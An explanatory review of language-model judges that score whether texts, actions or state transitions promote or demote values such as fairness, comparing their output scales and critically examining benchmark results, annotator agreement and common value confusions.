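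A judge can only consider facts that the description includes, so its verdict can change when a detail is added. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, health is barely relevant to "Leticia kisses Marco", but it becomes relevant and counts against the kiss when the description adds that Marco is sick.

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, trained a later judge, ValueLlama, partly on the same data. Its score for a value is:

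score = P(supports) − P(opposes)

If "supports" has a probability of 0.7 and "opposes" has a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.6. ValueLlama treats a value as unmeasured if it is probably not relevant or if the most likely label is neutral.

Ye and colleagues use ValueLlama to find out what a writer values. They have another model break a long text into short statements, then average the statements' scores. In their illustration, a diarist who hands found money to a police officer gets a positive score for benevolence, and the wish to do well in an exam counts towards achievement and self-direction. Averaging suits a profile of a diarist but works less well for a transition, because the average could hide one serious harm among nine trivial benefits.

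In *ValuePilot*, Luo, Lam and colleagues (2025) designed a judge whose output looks most like the value function in the alignment formula. They had GPT-4 write scenarios with up to ten possible actions and score each action from −1 to 1 for the values involved. A score of −1 means the action strongly contradicts the value, 0 means the two are unrelated, and 1 means the action strongly agrees with it. People reviewed the data, and the researchers then trained a small network on it to score actions for six values, including fairness. The full dataset contains about 100,000 actions.

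Each score applies to an action in a described situation and has a direction and a size. The network learned its scale from GPT-4, so a score of 0.6 does not necessarily mean twice the effect of 0.3.

A designer should also take the scores directly from the network. Luo and colleagues next blend each score with a term for how important the value is to the user, and this term is the same whether the score is positive or negative. An action that scores −1 for fairness therefore comes out at about −0.4 for someone who cares a great deal about fairness and about −0.7 for someone who doesn't care at all. Luo and colleagues later weight the values by importance, which partly corrects this when they rank actions, but the blended score would still be a misleading measure of how much the action demotes fairness.

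### Ranking texts against each other

It's often easier to say which of two things is fairer than to say how fair each one is. *VALUEFLOW* uses such comparisons to measure intensity, because models agreed more on the order of texts than on their ratings. For each of 32 values, it collected up to 10,000 texts and had language models choose the more supportive text in each of many pairs. Each text was the starting point for about 30 comparisons. If one text opposes the value and the other is unrelated to it, the model should choose the unrelated one.

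The developers then turned the choices into scores with the Plackett–Luce model, a statistical model of rankings. For two texts with scores a and b, it gives the probability that the first one wins:

P(first wins) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If the first text wins three-quarters of its comparisons with the second, the gap between their scores should be ln 3, or about 1.1. A fitting procedure finds the scores that make all the observed choices most likely, and the developers then rescale them to run from −10 to 10. For benevolence, a text about rescuing people from concentration camps gets +8.5, and one about not helping an old lady up gets −7.5.

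These scored texts serve as anchors for judging new ones. A language model ranks the new text several times, each time among different anchors from different parts of the scale. The anchors' scores stay fixed, and the new text gets the score that best explains its positions in the rankings.

Comparisons show which text supports a value more, but not whether a given text supports or opposes it. The rescaling sets zero at the average score of the collected texts, so a neutral text gets a negative score if those texts support the value on average. The developers limit this problem by balancing supporting and opposing texts. They also have seven models check the scores, and ask people to correct any score that at least two models flag as implausible.

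For the alignment formula, the safest approach is to score the states before and after a transition and use the difference:

preference = (score after − score before) / 20

The result lies between −1 and 1. Any error in the position of zero cancels out, so it doesn't affect the relative alignment of two norms either. The method can't register changes beyond its most extreme anchors. If a state is already less fair than every anchor and then gets worse, the scores before and after are both near the bottom of the scale, and their difference is close to 0.

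A designer who only needs the direction of the change can skip the anchors and ask the judge which of the two states is fairer. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) includes a prompt of this form for judging which of two responses expresses a value more, with ties allowed. When the judge compares the states before and after a transition, the designer can score its answer as −1 if the earlier state is fairer, 0 for a tie and +1 if the later state is fairer.

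### Reading a value from an embedding

A designer can also get a score without asking the model a question. Language models can represent a text as an embedding, a long list of numbers that captures much of its meaning and can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. If texts that support fairness lie in one direction from texts that oppose it, a text's position along that direction gives a score. *VALUEFLOW* calculates such directions by subtracting the average embedding of opposing texts from that of supporting texts, and uses them to check that its embedding keeps different values apart.

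Separating values in this way can be difficult. *Value as Semantic Embedding* describes an early attempt to read both moral value and personal pleasure from GPT-3.5 embeddings. Leshinskaya and Chakroff could separate each of these from an unrelated property, but not from each other. Winning the lottery scored as morally good, and losing one's wallet as morally bad. A fairness score with the same flaw would rise with any good news, and the flaw would be hard to notice because an embedding comes with no justification to check.

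### Which outputs the formula can use

Some judges score how much a text shows a value, but not whether it supports or opposes that value. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a detector that returns 1 if a text shows a value and 0 if it doesn't. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses a six-step scale from no emphasis on a value to very strong emphasis. Neither score is enough on its own for the alignment formula, which must distinguish gains from losses. Another prompt in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* covers both with a five-step scale from "strongly opposes" to "strongly aligns".

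| Judge | Output | Kind of scale | Use in the alignment formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* | 0 or 1 | Label | None, since it lacks direction |
| *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* | Six steps of emphasis | Order | None, since it lacks direction |
| *Value Lens* and its successor | Seven labels | Five in order, two outside it | Possible once the designer assigns numbers |
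| *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* | Five steps from opposition to alignment | Order | Possible once the designer assigns numbers |
| ValueJudge | −1, 0, +1 or absent | Label with direction | Direct, with absent as 0, but ignores intensity |
| *Value Kaleidoscope* and ValueLlama | Probabilities of labels | Number | Possible, but size reflects certainty |
| *ValuePilot* | −1 to 1 | Number | Direct |
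| *VALUEFLOW* | −10 to 10 | Order turned into a number | Best as a difference between two states |
| Embedding | Position along a line | Number | Possible once the designer sets the zero and the unit |

The last column covers only the form of the output. Most of these judges were built to score what a text expresses, so a number that fits the formula may still not measure whether a state or action promotes a value.

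### A prompt for fairness

For the mutual-aid community that supports older people, a prompt for judging one transition might look like this:

> In this community, fairness means that the volunteers share the tasks evenly. Compare the state after the action with the state before it. Judge only the effect on fairness, not whether the action was sensible or what anyone said about it. If fairness is not at stake, answer "not at stake". Otherwise, answer with a whole number from −2 (much less fair) to +2 (much fairer) and give your reason in one sentence.
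>
> Before: Ana has done six tasks this month, Ben three and Carla one.
> Action: The app assigns the next four tasks to Carla, who completes them.
> After: Ana has done six tasks, Ben three and Carla five.

The work is now more evenly spread, so a positive score seems right. Dividing it by 2 gives a number that the formula can use. Even this short prompt forces the designer to make many choices:

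- The definition of fairness determines what the description must include. Under the single mothers' rule about asking and giving, the prompt would also need to say how often each person asked for help.
- The description counts tasks and not hours. If Carla's four tasks were quick errands and Ana's six took whole afternoons, the work is less even than it looks.
- The prompt uses the state before the action as its baseline. The designer could instead ask what would have happened otherwise. If Ana would have taken all four tasks, assigning them to Carla made a much bigger difference.
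- The judge could consider only the next state or also later effects, such as Carla quitting from exhaustion. The alignment formula already adds up later transitions, so including their effects here would count them twice.
- The prompt doesn't mention the norm behind the assignment. Adding that the app follows a "fair shares" rule would tell the judge what the rule is for, but might also push the score up whatever the rule does.
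- "Not at stake" is separate from 0 in the answer, and the designer has to decide whether to keep them apart in the records.
- Five steps give some information about intensity, but the designer has to decide whether +2 really counts twice as much as +1. Three steps avoid the question by ignoring intensity.
- The designer can ask about fairness alone or about all values at once. A single prompt for ten values is cheaper, but the model may let its answer on one value influence the others.
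- The formula has no use for the one-sentence reason, but a person can check it. If the reason is that Carla was kind to help, the judge has scored benevolence and called it fairness.

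## Tests against texts labelled by people

The simplest way to test a judge is to give it texts that people have labelled and count how often its labels match theirs. Nearly all the available labels concern the values a text expresses, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well the judge can tell whether a state or action promotes a value.

### The ValueEval data

Several tests use sentences from ValueEval'24, a 2024 competition in detecting values. *Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024) describes the source as 2,648 news articles and political manifestos in nine languages. More than 70 value scholars marked passages in these texts and chose, from Schwartz's nineteen values, the ones each passage refers to most. The organisers then split the texts into 74,231 sentences, gave the competing teams the labels for 59,662 of them, and kept back the labels for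 the other 14,569 to use for scoring.

About half of the sentences refer to no value. The most common value, societal security, appears in 8.6% of sentences, and humility in 0.2%. A judge therefore has to leave most values unmarked in most sentences.

The annotators often disagreed. Kiesel and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of Cohen's kappa that works for any number of raters. It was 0.546 overall and ranged from 0.367 for the German texts to 0.696 for the Greek ones, with English at 0.409. The leader of each language team then discussed the disputed sentences with the team and settled on one set of labels, so the final labels should be more reliable than the original ones. Alpha doesn't measure how often a new annotator would match the final labels, which is the figure a judge's score should be compared with.

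Some of the variation comes from the language teams. They found a value in 30.4% of the French sentences and 85.9% of the Hebrew ones, a difference that is hard to explain by the texts alone. Legkas, Christodoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Hierocles of Alexandria at Touché*, attribute it partly to different annotation styles and warn that similar sentences in two languages may have different labels. A judge that applied one standard to all nine languages would lose points for doing so.

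The annotators also saw the whole text, whereas most systems get one sentence at a time. Legkas and colleagues give the example of an American article in which a speaker says that Hispanic voters are "getting vibes of a communist Cuba". The annotators labelled this sentence self-direction–action, but on its own it could just as well concern societal security, the label of the sentence before it. Legkas and colleagues gave their system the two preceding sentences and the values assigned to them, and it won the detection task with an F1 of 0.39, compared with 0.06 for random guessing.

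### Attained or constrained

Systems in the competition also had to decide whether a sentence presents a value as attained or constrained, the closest labels to promotion and demotion. For security, "attained" means that something becomes safer or healthier, and "constrained" means that something hinders safety or health. The best systems scored an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.52 for random guessing.

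So judging direction looks much easier than detecting values, but the organisers scored direction only where annotators had paired a sentence with a value. A system couldn't lose points for assigning a direction to a value the sentence didn't involve. Random guessing is also a weak baseline. One team used GPT-4o for detection and didn't attempt to judge direction, yet its submission scored 0.70 on that task. A system that always answered "attained" would get the same score if 54% of the references were attained and F1 were calculated for that answer.

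The labels also mix effects with wishes, because "attained" covers both things that are attained and things that *should* be. An article reporting that burglaries have fallen and a manifesto promising to reduce them would both count as attaining security, although only the article describes an improvement. A test of whether a model can judge promotion could use only the sentences that report events. But those sentences already describe the effect, and working out the effect is the harder part of evaluating a norm.

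### Value Lens and its successor

De la Cruz Fernández and colleagues tested the detection step of Value Lens on 7,600 ValueEval sentences, using Llama 4 Scout. They call these the validation set, but that set has 14,904 sentences, so they apparently used about half of it. Value Lens had a micro F1 of 0.328, third in their comparison behind two fine-tuned competition entries with 0.390 and 0.350.

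That ranking mixes two metrics and two sets of sentences. The figures for the competition entries match their official macro F1 scores on the 14,569 test sentences, while the figure for Value Lens is a micro F1 on validation sentences. De la Cruz Fernández and colleagues list scores for each of the nineteen values, and averaging these gives a fairer comparison, with 0.30 for Value Lens and 0.36 for the best entry. The gap is still about 0.06, so the difference in metric doesn't matter much. The difference in sentences might matter, because the validation sample could have been easier or harder than the test set.

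The scores vary much more between values than between the two systems:

| Value | Value Lens | Best fine-tuned entry |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism–nature | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Tradition | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Conformity–rules | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Security–societal | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Universalism–concern | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Benevolence–dependability | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Universalism–tolerance | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Security–personal | 0.10 | 0.42 |
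| Humility | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Nature probably scores highest because texts about the environment use distinctive words. Universalism–concern, which includes equality, scores only slightly above average. The low score for personal security is more surprising. The fine-tuned system reached 0.42, so the annotators must have applied the label consistently enough for a model to learn it from examples, but Llama 4 evidently couldn't work out their usage from the written specification. For humility, the fine-tuned system had very few examples to learn from and scored zero, whereas Value Lens, which needs no examples, found at least a few cases.

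Pooled over all values, Value Lens had a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 0.48. Three in four of its labels were wrong, and it missed about half of the values that the annotators had marked. It assigned about 1.9 labels for each label from the annotators (recall divided by precision). The wrong labels matter for alignment because every detected value goes on to the grading step, where a norm could receive a score for tradition or power without affecting either.

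De la Cruz and colleagues later tested the successor with five open models. The last column of the table gives the same ratio of recall to precision.

| Model | Micro F1 | Precision | Recall | Labels per annotators' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.341 | 0.275 | 0.448 | 1.6 |
| gpt-oss | 0.336 | 0.340 | 0.332 | 1.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.328 | 0.248 | 0.481 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.323 | 0.347 | 0.302 | 0.9 |
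| Qwen3 | 0.322 | 0.391 | 0.275 | 0.7 |

This confirms that the original result didn't depend on one model, but it isn't an independent replication because the same research group ran it, again with 7,600 sentences from the same collection.

De la Cruz and colleagues conclude from the narrow range that the design of the system matters more than the choice of model. Their experiment can't establish that, because all five models ran inside the same design. They would have to compare the design with a plain prompt, and they leave tests that remove parts of the system to future work. Inconsistent labels could also explain the narrow range, since they would limit every model's performance to some extent.

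Llama 4 assigned almost three times as many labels as Qwen3, although their F1 scores were similar. A designer who replaced Qwen3 with Llama 4 would find values at stake in far more transitions, and the degree of alignment could change.

All of these figures are for detection. The developers have not yet checked the seven strength labels against human judgement, so the part of Value Lens that would supply the number for the alignment formula remains untested. They could start with the attained and constrained labels in the same dataset, for example by testing whether Value Lens ever assigns "strong support" to a value that the annotators marked as constrained.

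### Training on the labels or prompting

Value Lens relies on prompts, while most of the competition entries were smaller models fine-tuned on the labelled sentences. In 2024, the winner was a fine-tuned entry that scored 0.39, and the organisers' basic fine-tuned model scored 0.24. The team that used GPT-4o gave it the value descriptions from the annotators' guide and scored 0.25. Part of its gap with the winner came from the prompt, which allowed at most one value per sentence.

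*EAVIT* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gap between the two approaches on the previous year's competition data, which consists of 9,324 short arguments labelled with twenty categories of values. EAVIT's own method combines the two. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model labels each text five times, and the values it assigns consistently count as present. GPT-4o then judges the values that Llama assigned only some of the time, using a prompt that defines only those values, on average about three of the twenty.

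| Method | F1 on the 2023 test set |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, prompted | 0.27 |
| BERT, an older and smaller model, fine-tuned | 0.41 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned in the ordinary way | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, one prompt for all values | 0.52 |
| Winner of the 2023 competition, fine-tuned | 0.56 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned with EAVIT's method | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, one prompt per value, with reasoning | 0.58 |
| EAVIT with GPT-4o | 0.69 |

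EAVIT adds three things to ordinary fine-tuning. First, GPT-4o-mini wrote a short explanation for each correct label, and Llama learned to produce the explanation along with the value. Second, GPT-4o-mini wrote about 8,000 extra arguments, many of them for values that were rare in the original data. Third, the training covered the definitions of the values. These additions raised Llama's score from 0.45 to 0.57, about level with the best prompted result.

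These scores are higher than those on the 2024 data mainly because the 2024 data is harder. Values appear in it much less often, and its sentences come from running text instead of self-contained arguments. The organisers ran the 2023 winner on the 2024 data without retraining it, and its F1 fell from 0.56 to 0.20. Kiesel and colleagues concluded that value detectors don't yet work reliably across different kinds of text.

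That drop is probably more relevant to a designer of norms than any of the winning scores. Descriptions of states and actions are yet another kind of text, and few designers will have thousands of labelled examples from their own system. A model fine-tuned on news may do no better on these descriptions than the 2023 winner did on the 2024 sentences, where it scored below GPT-4o, which had no training on either dataset. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a hospital or an app that can collect its own labels.

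### ValueJudge and its two annotators

Rakshit and colleagues tested ValueJudge on advice written by language models and on steps of the reasoning behind that advice. ValueJudge's kappa with human labels was about 0.62. Two people labelling independently had a kappa of 0.75 on whether a value was present and 0.81 on the full set of labels, which includes direction.

The paper's main text reports testing the judge on 240 examples, but the appendix describes 160 passages and gives human agreement on presence as 0.81, not 0.75. The 0.81 figure is more plausible. Two people who disagree about whether a value is present also disagree about its full label, so it would be odd for agreement on presence to be much lower than agreement on the full label.

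With either version, the judge agrees with people less than people agree with each other. The real gap may be larger. According to the appendix, the two annotators worked out the test labels together, and people may match reference labels more often than they match one another, as they did in the Russian study by Chetvergov and colleagues.

The 0.62 is also a little too high if the final test reused passages that Rakshit and colleagues had used to tighten the judge's definitions. The figure combines presence and direction, so a judge that missed some values but never got a direction wrong could have the same kappa as one that found every value but reversed a few. A designer would much prefer the judge that misses values, because in the alignment formula a missed value adds 0, while a reversed one turns a gain into a loss.

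ValueJudge is still the best-supported of these judges on direction, because it is the only one whose direction labels people checked. However, those people judged what a text recommends, which advice usually states openly.

### Which values models confuse

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which mistakes a judge makes. Chetvergov and colleagues studied these mistakes using their 1,000 Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. The texts came from collections of messages on sensitive topics, inappropriate and appropriate messages, and ethical dilemmas. Each model received the names of the ten values without definitions and ranked the three that each text expressed most clearly. They tested 21 models but left one out of the main analysis because it often failed to give a usable answer.

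The remaining 20 models put the right value first 68.3% of the time and had it among their three choices 89.2% of the time. The best of them, Gemma-4-26B, put it first for 85.9% of the texts. Of the wrong answers, 50.9% were next to the right value on Schwartz's circle. To check that this wasn't just because some models overused some labels, the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among its mistakes, and the share next to the right value fell to 24.4%.

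When the model wrongly chose a neighbour of the right value, the right value was its second or third choice in 87.5% of cases, compared with 47.2% for other mistakes. Asking a judge for a single value therefore discards a runner-up that is often correct. The judge doesn't have to choose between values if the prompt asks about each one separately.

Eight confusions between labels recurred across the models, and in several of them the models mostly mistook one label for the other, rather than the reverse. The researchers read 62 texts that at least half of the models had got wrong in the same way, and described the error in each.

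| Right value | Model's answer | Frequency | Frequency of the reverse | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% | Concern for everyone becomes care for particular people |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% | The safety that a rule brings replaces obedience to the rule |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% | An inherited practice becomes mere obedience |
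| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% | Signs of pleasure hide the wish for novelty |

The models confuse stimulation and hedonism in both directions, so many of those errors may cancel out in a large sample. Their confusion of universalism with benevolence doesn't cancel out, because they choose universalism too rarely. Universalism was the right answer for 10% of the texts but made up only 5.8% of the models' answers, and its recall of 47.5% was the lowest of the ten values. When the models did choose it, they were right 83.3% of the time.

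This is a problem for measuring equality, which belongs to universalism. A model could judge that a norm giving everyone the same access to medicine promotes kindness but not equality. The prompt may be partly the cause, because "benevolence" is an ordinary word, while "universalism" is a technical term that the models had to interpret without a definition. Chetvergov and colleagues acknowledge that definitions or examples could change the pattern.

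The errors also distort totals. If an analyst used the models' answers to describe which values a collection of texts expresses, openness to change would be 4.9 percentage points higher than in the reference labels, conservation 3.0 points lower and self-transcendence 1.8 points lower. Of all the mistakes, 55.5% crossed from one of the four groups to another. Mistaking universalism for benevolence doesn't contribute to the shift, since both belong to self-transcendence. Reading protection as domination, another recurring mistake, does contribute because it moves a text from security to power, which are neighbouring values in different groups.

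Individual models had very different weaknesses. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B answered "benevolence" for 80% of the universalism texts. SOLAR-10.7B labelled hedonism as stimulation 71% of the time, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled stimulation as hedonism 66% of the time. Models from the same family were barely more alike than models from different families. A designer who wants to correct for a judge's errors therefore has to measure them for the exact model in use.

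### What the selection of texts does to the scores

The Russian texts were easier to label than a random sample would have been, because they were chosen from texts on which two models agreed. Chetvergov and colleagues had ValueLlama label 70,649 texts. GPT-4.1-mini then labelled 43,165 of them and could answer "none". The two models chose the same value for 14,516 texts, about a third. Agreement ranged from 19% for texts that ValueLlama had labelled as stimulation to 58% for those it had labelled as power. The researchers kept the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value from those on which the models agreed.

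Two models are more likely to agree when a text is clear, so keeping only the texts they agree on removes many of the unclear ones. Suppose that half of 100 texts are clear, and that three judges are each right about 95% of the clear texts and 50% of the unclear ones, or 72.5% overall. If the judges make their mistakes independently and spread them evenly over the nine wrong values, two of them will agree on about 59 texts, of which 45 are clear. If the answer those two agree on is used as the label, the third judge matches it on about 83% of the 59 texts, even though its judgement hasn't improved.

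The selection also favours texts that are clear to language models, which may not be those that are clear to people. If models share a bias, such as associating rules with safety, two of them can agree on a wrong label, and a third model with the same bias will be marked correct for giving it. Both human annotators confirmed the label for only 611 of the 1,000 texts. On those 611, the models' accuracy was 70.6%, and all eight confusions remained. So doubtful labels aren't the main cause of the models' mistakes, although these 611 texts had been through the same selection.

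Gemma-4-26B matched the reference labels more often than the human annotators did. Each value has exactly 100 texts, so chance agreement is 10%, and the kappas are about 0.84 for Gemma, 0.65 for the average model and 0.76 for a person. The reference labels came from other language models, so Gemma's higher agreement with them doesn't show that it understands values better than people do.

The kappa of 0.58 between two people doesn't have this problem, because neither person's label depended on a model. It probably still overstates how well people would agree on ordinary texts, because the texts were selected for clarity. It may also understate agreement, because the annotators had to choose one value per text. Two people who both saw security and conformity in a text could pick different ones and count as disagreeing. Rakshit and colleagues let their annotators mark several values and gave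 the judge stricter definitions, and the two people agreed much more. Human agreement on value labels therefore varies between studies, and a judge needs to be compared with agreement measured on its own texts with its own instructions.

### Why 0.33 and 0.62 are not comparable

Value Lens's F1 of 0.33 and ValueJudge's kappa of 0.62 are not directly comparable, because F1 ignores the cases where the judge and the reference labels both mark a value as absent, while kappa counts them. If 80% of texts express a value, a judge that always answers yes has an F1 of 0.89 for that value and a kappa of 0.

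For rare values, however, the two measures are usually close. In the ValueEval data, the annotators marked about 3% of all possible sentence-value pairs. At that rate, Value Lens's precision and recall would give a kappa of about 0.30. The choice of measure therefore explains little of the gap between 0.33 and 0.62, and most of it must come from the tests themselves. Value Lens had to find nineteen values in single sentences from news articles and manifestos, labelled by dozens of people who had read the whole text. ValueJudge had to find ten values in pieces of advice and single steps of reasoning, labelled by two people whose labels had helped to shape its definitions. To find out which judge is better, someone would have to run both on the same texts.

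The Russian accuracy of 68.3% comes from a third kind of test, in which every text expresses exactly one of ten values. A model therefore never has to recognise that a text expresses no value. "No value" is the right answer for about half of the sentences in the ValueEval data, and it will often be right for the transitions in a simulation.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026. ValueJudge runs on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and the models that Chetvergov and colleagues name are mostly small or open ones. The results are mixed on whether a stronger model would help. In the Russian study, the best model did far better than the average, so there seems to be room for improvement at telling clear cases apart. On the ValueEval sentences, five quite different models scored within 0.02 of each other, and gpt-oss, with 120 billion parameters, did slightly worse than Gemma 3 with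 27 billion. If this is because the annotators applied the labels in ways that no written definition captures, a more capable model would be limited in the same way, and examples from the annotators would help more.

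## Tests on actions, outcomes and scenes

Suppose a school moves its free breakfast from 7:30 to 7:00. The notice doesn't mention fairness, so a model that checks for expressed values would find nothing. To judge what the change promotes, a model has to predict its effects, for example that pupils on the late bus will miss the meal. It also has to account for who those pupils are, whether they have breakfast at home, and which meaning of fairness applies. The change makes little difference if fairness means offering everyone the same thing, but it may be a serious loss if fairness means feeding the children who most need a meal.

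A judge that does well on labelled texts could still fail at any of these. Several studies use actions, game outcomes or scenes as test items, but most of them don't require the judge to do the whole task.

### Game outcomes

In an early experiment, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, asked GPT-3 which outcomes of a two-player game met a given standard. They used four classic games with four possible outcomes each, and four standards:

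- Total welfare: the players' rewards add up to as much as possible.
- Equality: both players get the same.
- Rawlsian fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls: the worse-off player gets as much as possible.
- Pareto-optimality: neither player could get more without the other getting less.

The prompt listed the rewards and asked GPT-3 to define the standard, reason step by step and name the outcomes that met it. The right answers follow from the definitions, so the test needed no human raters. For the game called Chicken, they are:

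| Rewards | Total welfare | Equality | Rawlsian fairness | Pareto-optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 3 and 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 0 and 0 | No | Yes | No | No |

Equality and Rawlsian fairness are both common meanings of "fair", yet they disagree about the outcome in which both players end up with nothing.

An answer scored 0 if it included any wrong outcome. Otherwise, its score was the share of right outcomes it included. GPT-3 averaged 0.61 when the prompt named a standard and 0.19 when it didn't, while random answers would score about 0.13. The average covers only 16 combinations of game and standard, each in a regular and a scrambled version. Scrambling changed which rewards went with which moves, and it cut the gain from naming the standard from 0.48 to 0.36. Kwon and colleagues suspect that GPT-3's training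 data included the regular versions of these games.

GPT-3 defined three of the standards correctly but got Rawlsian fairness only partly right. It described the least a player could get against an opponent who maximises their own reward, rather than how the worse-off player fares. It also sometimes misapplied definitions it had stated correctly.

A current model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-3 with such small numbers. But the prompt gave the judge everyone's reward, so it didn't have to predict consequences or work out who was affected. The test therefore measures how well a model applies a stated standard to a known result, which is the easiest part of judging whether something promotes a value.

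*GT-HarmBench* (2026) uses some of the same standards to score models that play the games themselves. One measure is how often the models' joint choice gives the worse-off player the highest possible payoff. A model could recognise the fairest outcome and still act in its own interest, or reach that outcome without recognising it as the fairest. The results are therefore only weak evidence of how models would perform as judges.

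### Labels that people approve

Everyday actions are harder to test because nobody supplies rewards for them. *Value Kaleidoscope* had workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, check about a tenth of GPT-4's labels. The three annotators unanimously approved 91% of the values, rights and duties that GPT-4 listed as relevant to an action. They also unanimously accepted GPT-4's direction for 87% of the labels.

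Those figures are high, but the annotators saw GPT-4's answers and explanations and only had to accept or reject them. Someone who would have answered "opposes" might accept "depends on the context" if it comes with a fluent explanation. In the Russian study by Chetvergov and colleagues, the two annotators didn't see the reference label. Both chose it for only 61% of the texts, although at least one did for 95%. The tasks differ too much to show how much of the gap comes from seeing the answer first. A designer who wants to know whether people would reach the same judgement independently needs labels from people who haven't seen the model's answer.

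The *Value Kaleidoscope* annotators could also add values that GPT-4 had missed, and did so 0.35% of the time. The rate may be low because the lists were nearly complete, or because thinking of an overlooked value is much harder than ticking a box. The paper notes that the workers didn't seem to find it easy to add missing values.

Two sample outputs from the smaller model trained on these labels show what can go wrong:

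- For "Driving at the maximum speed of the road", the model's answer is that rule-following and law-abiding behaviour both oppose the action. Driving at the speed limit is legal, so the direction looks wrong, unless "maximum speed" means as fast as the car can go.
- For honking ten times at a driver who cuts in, the model's answer is that the value of safety supports the action and the right to safety opposes it. Honking could warn the other driver or startle them, and the labels don't show which effect each answer assumes.

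"Supports" also differs slightly from "promotes". The value of safety supports fitting a smoke alarm, but fitting one with a dead battery doesn't make anyone safer.

*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) checked labels in a similar way. Annotators looked at 290 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post already had a label for the main value at stake and a label for which side of the conflict endorses it more strongly. The annotators rated each label from 1 to 5 for how reasonable it was. Their ratings were within one point of each other more than 90% of the time, and the weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was about 0.70. These figures measure how much the annotators agreed about the quality of the labels, so two annotators who both gave a bad label a 1 would count as agreeing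 perfectly.

In *Value Alignment Tax* (2026), a language model writes actions instead of judging them. It receives a scenario, one of Schwartz's values and an instruction to express or suppress that value, and writes an action to fit. The dataset has 29,568 items, and 27 annotators checked 54 of them. They rated the actions' correctness 4.20 out of 5 on average, which suggests that the model can usually write an action that people recognise as serving or opposing a value. But writing a clear example is easier than judging an action that somebody else chose for mixed reasons.

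The study also gives an agreement figure of 0.89, the share of scenarios in which at least two annotators took the same stance (agree, disagree or neutral). This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. If three people rated each scenario and picked one of these stances at random, at least two would match 78% of the time. Since most ratings were favourable, chance agreement would be even higher.

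### Evidence about the people affected

*RobotValues* (2026), a benchmark of household robot actions, gives its model judge the scenario, the action and the reactions of the people affected, because an action that sounds considerate can still annoy the people it affects. The judge must check that the action clearly prioritises a value and that this reading is supported by the reactions, "not only by the action wording". If the evidence is uncertain, it must answer "false".

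This helps guard against judging by tone alone, and the judge doesn't have to guess how people will respond. But it still tests what an action prioritises, not what it achieves, and people may react well to an arrangement that is unfair to someone absent. The checklist also cannot record that an action demotes a value.

Text-based games have the advantage that an action's consequences can play out over many scenes. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023) has labels for thirteen kinds of ethical violation, four kinds of power-seeking and one measure of disutility. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) uses some of these labels to steer agents that play the games. Of the thirteen violations, it keeps the ten that appear most often in scenes with a choice. Steering an agent by the labels doesn't test whether the labels are right. If a betrayal isn't labeled as one, an agent that learns to betray people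 in that way will look well behaved.

### How ValuePilot checked its scores

Luo and colleagues used several methods to check the action scores GPT-4 wrote for ValuePilot, but none measured how closely its scores match the scores people would give independently.

Luo and colleagues first asked GPT-4, in a separate session, to identify the values in each scenario and its actions without seeing the original prompt, and discarded items where the answers differed. This check catches inconsistency but misses any mistake GPT-4 makes consistently. Four reviewers with backgrounds in AI and psychology then removed implausible actions and inconsistent scores. Luo and colleagues don't report how often the reviewers agreed with GPT-4 or with each other.

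On scenarios it hadn't seen, the trained network scored within 0.2 of the reference 66.7% of the time, with an average error of 0.19. The best general model in the comparison, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was within 0.2 for 51.6% of scores, with an average error of 0.24. Both the reference scores and the network's training data came from GPT-4, so the network had an advantage in reproducing GPT-4's scoring patterns. A score within the 0.2 margin can also have the wrong sign. If the reference is +0.09 and the network answers −0.09, the answer counts as accurate even though it turns a small gain into a small loss.

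In a final comparison with people, 40 participants rated how much they cared about each of the six values, then ranked the possible actions in 11 home scenarios by how willing they would be to choose each one. ValuePilot predicted these rankings from the participants' ratings.

| System | Similarity of rankings | Same first choice |
|---|---|---|
| ValuePilot | 73.2% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.2% | 38.0% |
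| ValuePilot without the participants' priorities | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| ValuePilot using only the action scores | 60.2% | 32.3% |

The similarity measure compares the top choice in two rankings, then the top two, the top three and so on, and averages the overlaps. The overlap is always complete by the end of the list, so even a random ranking would average 55% with ten actions and 60% with five. The last row of the table is therefore not far above chance on this measure, although its first choices probably beat chance more clearly.

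The comparison is a weak test of the action scores, so this result doesn't mean they are bad. People with different priorities should rank the same actions differently, so no single set of scores could match all of them. The comparison also measures whether the system can predict what someone would do, and a person might skip the fairest action because it's tiring or embarrassing.

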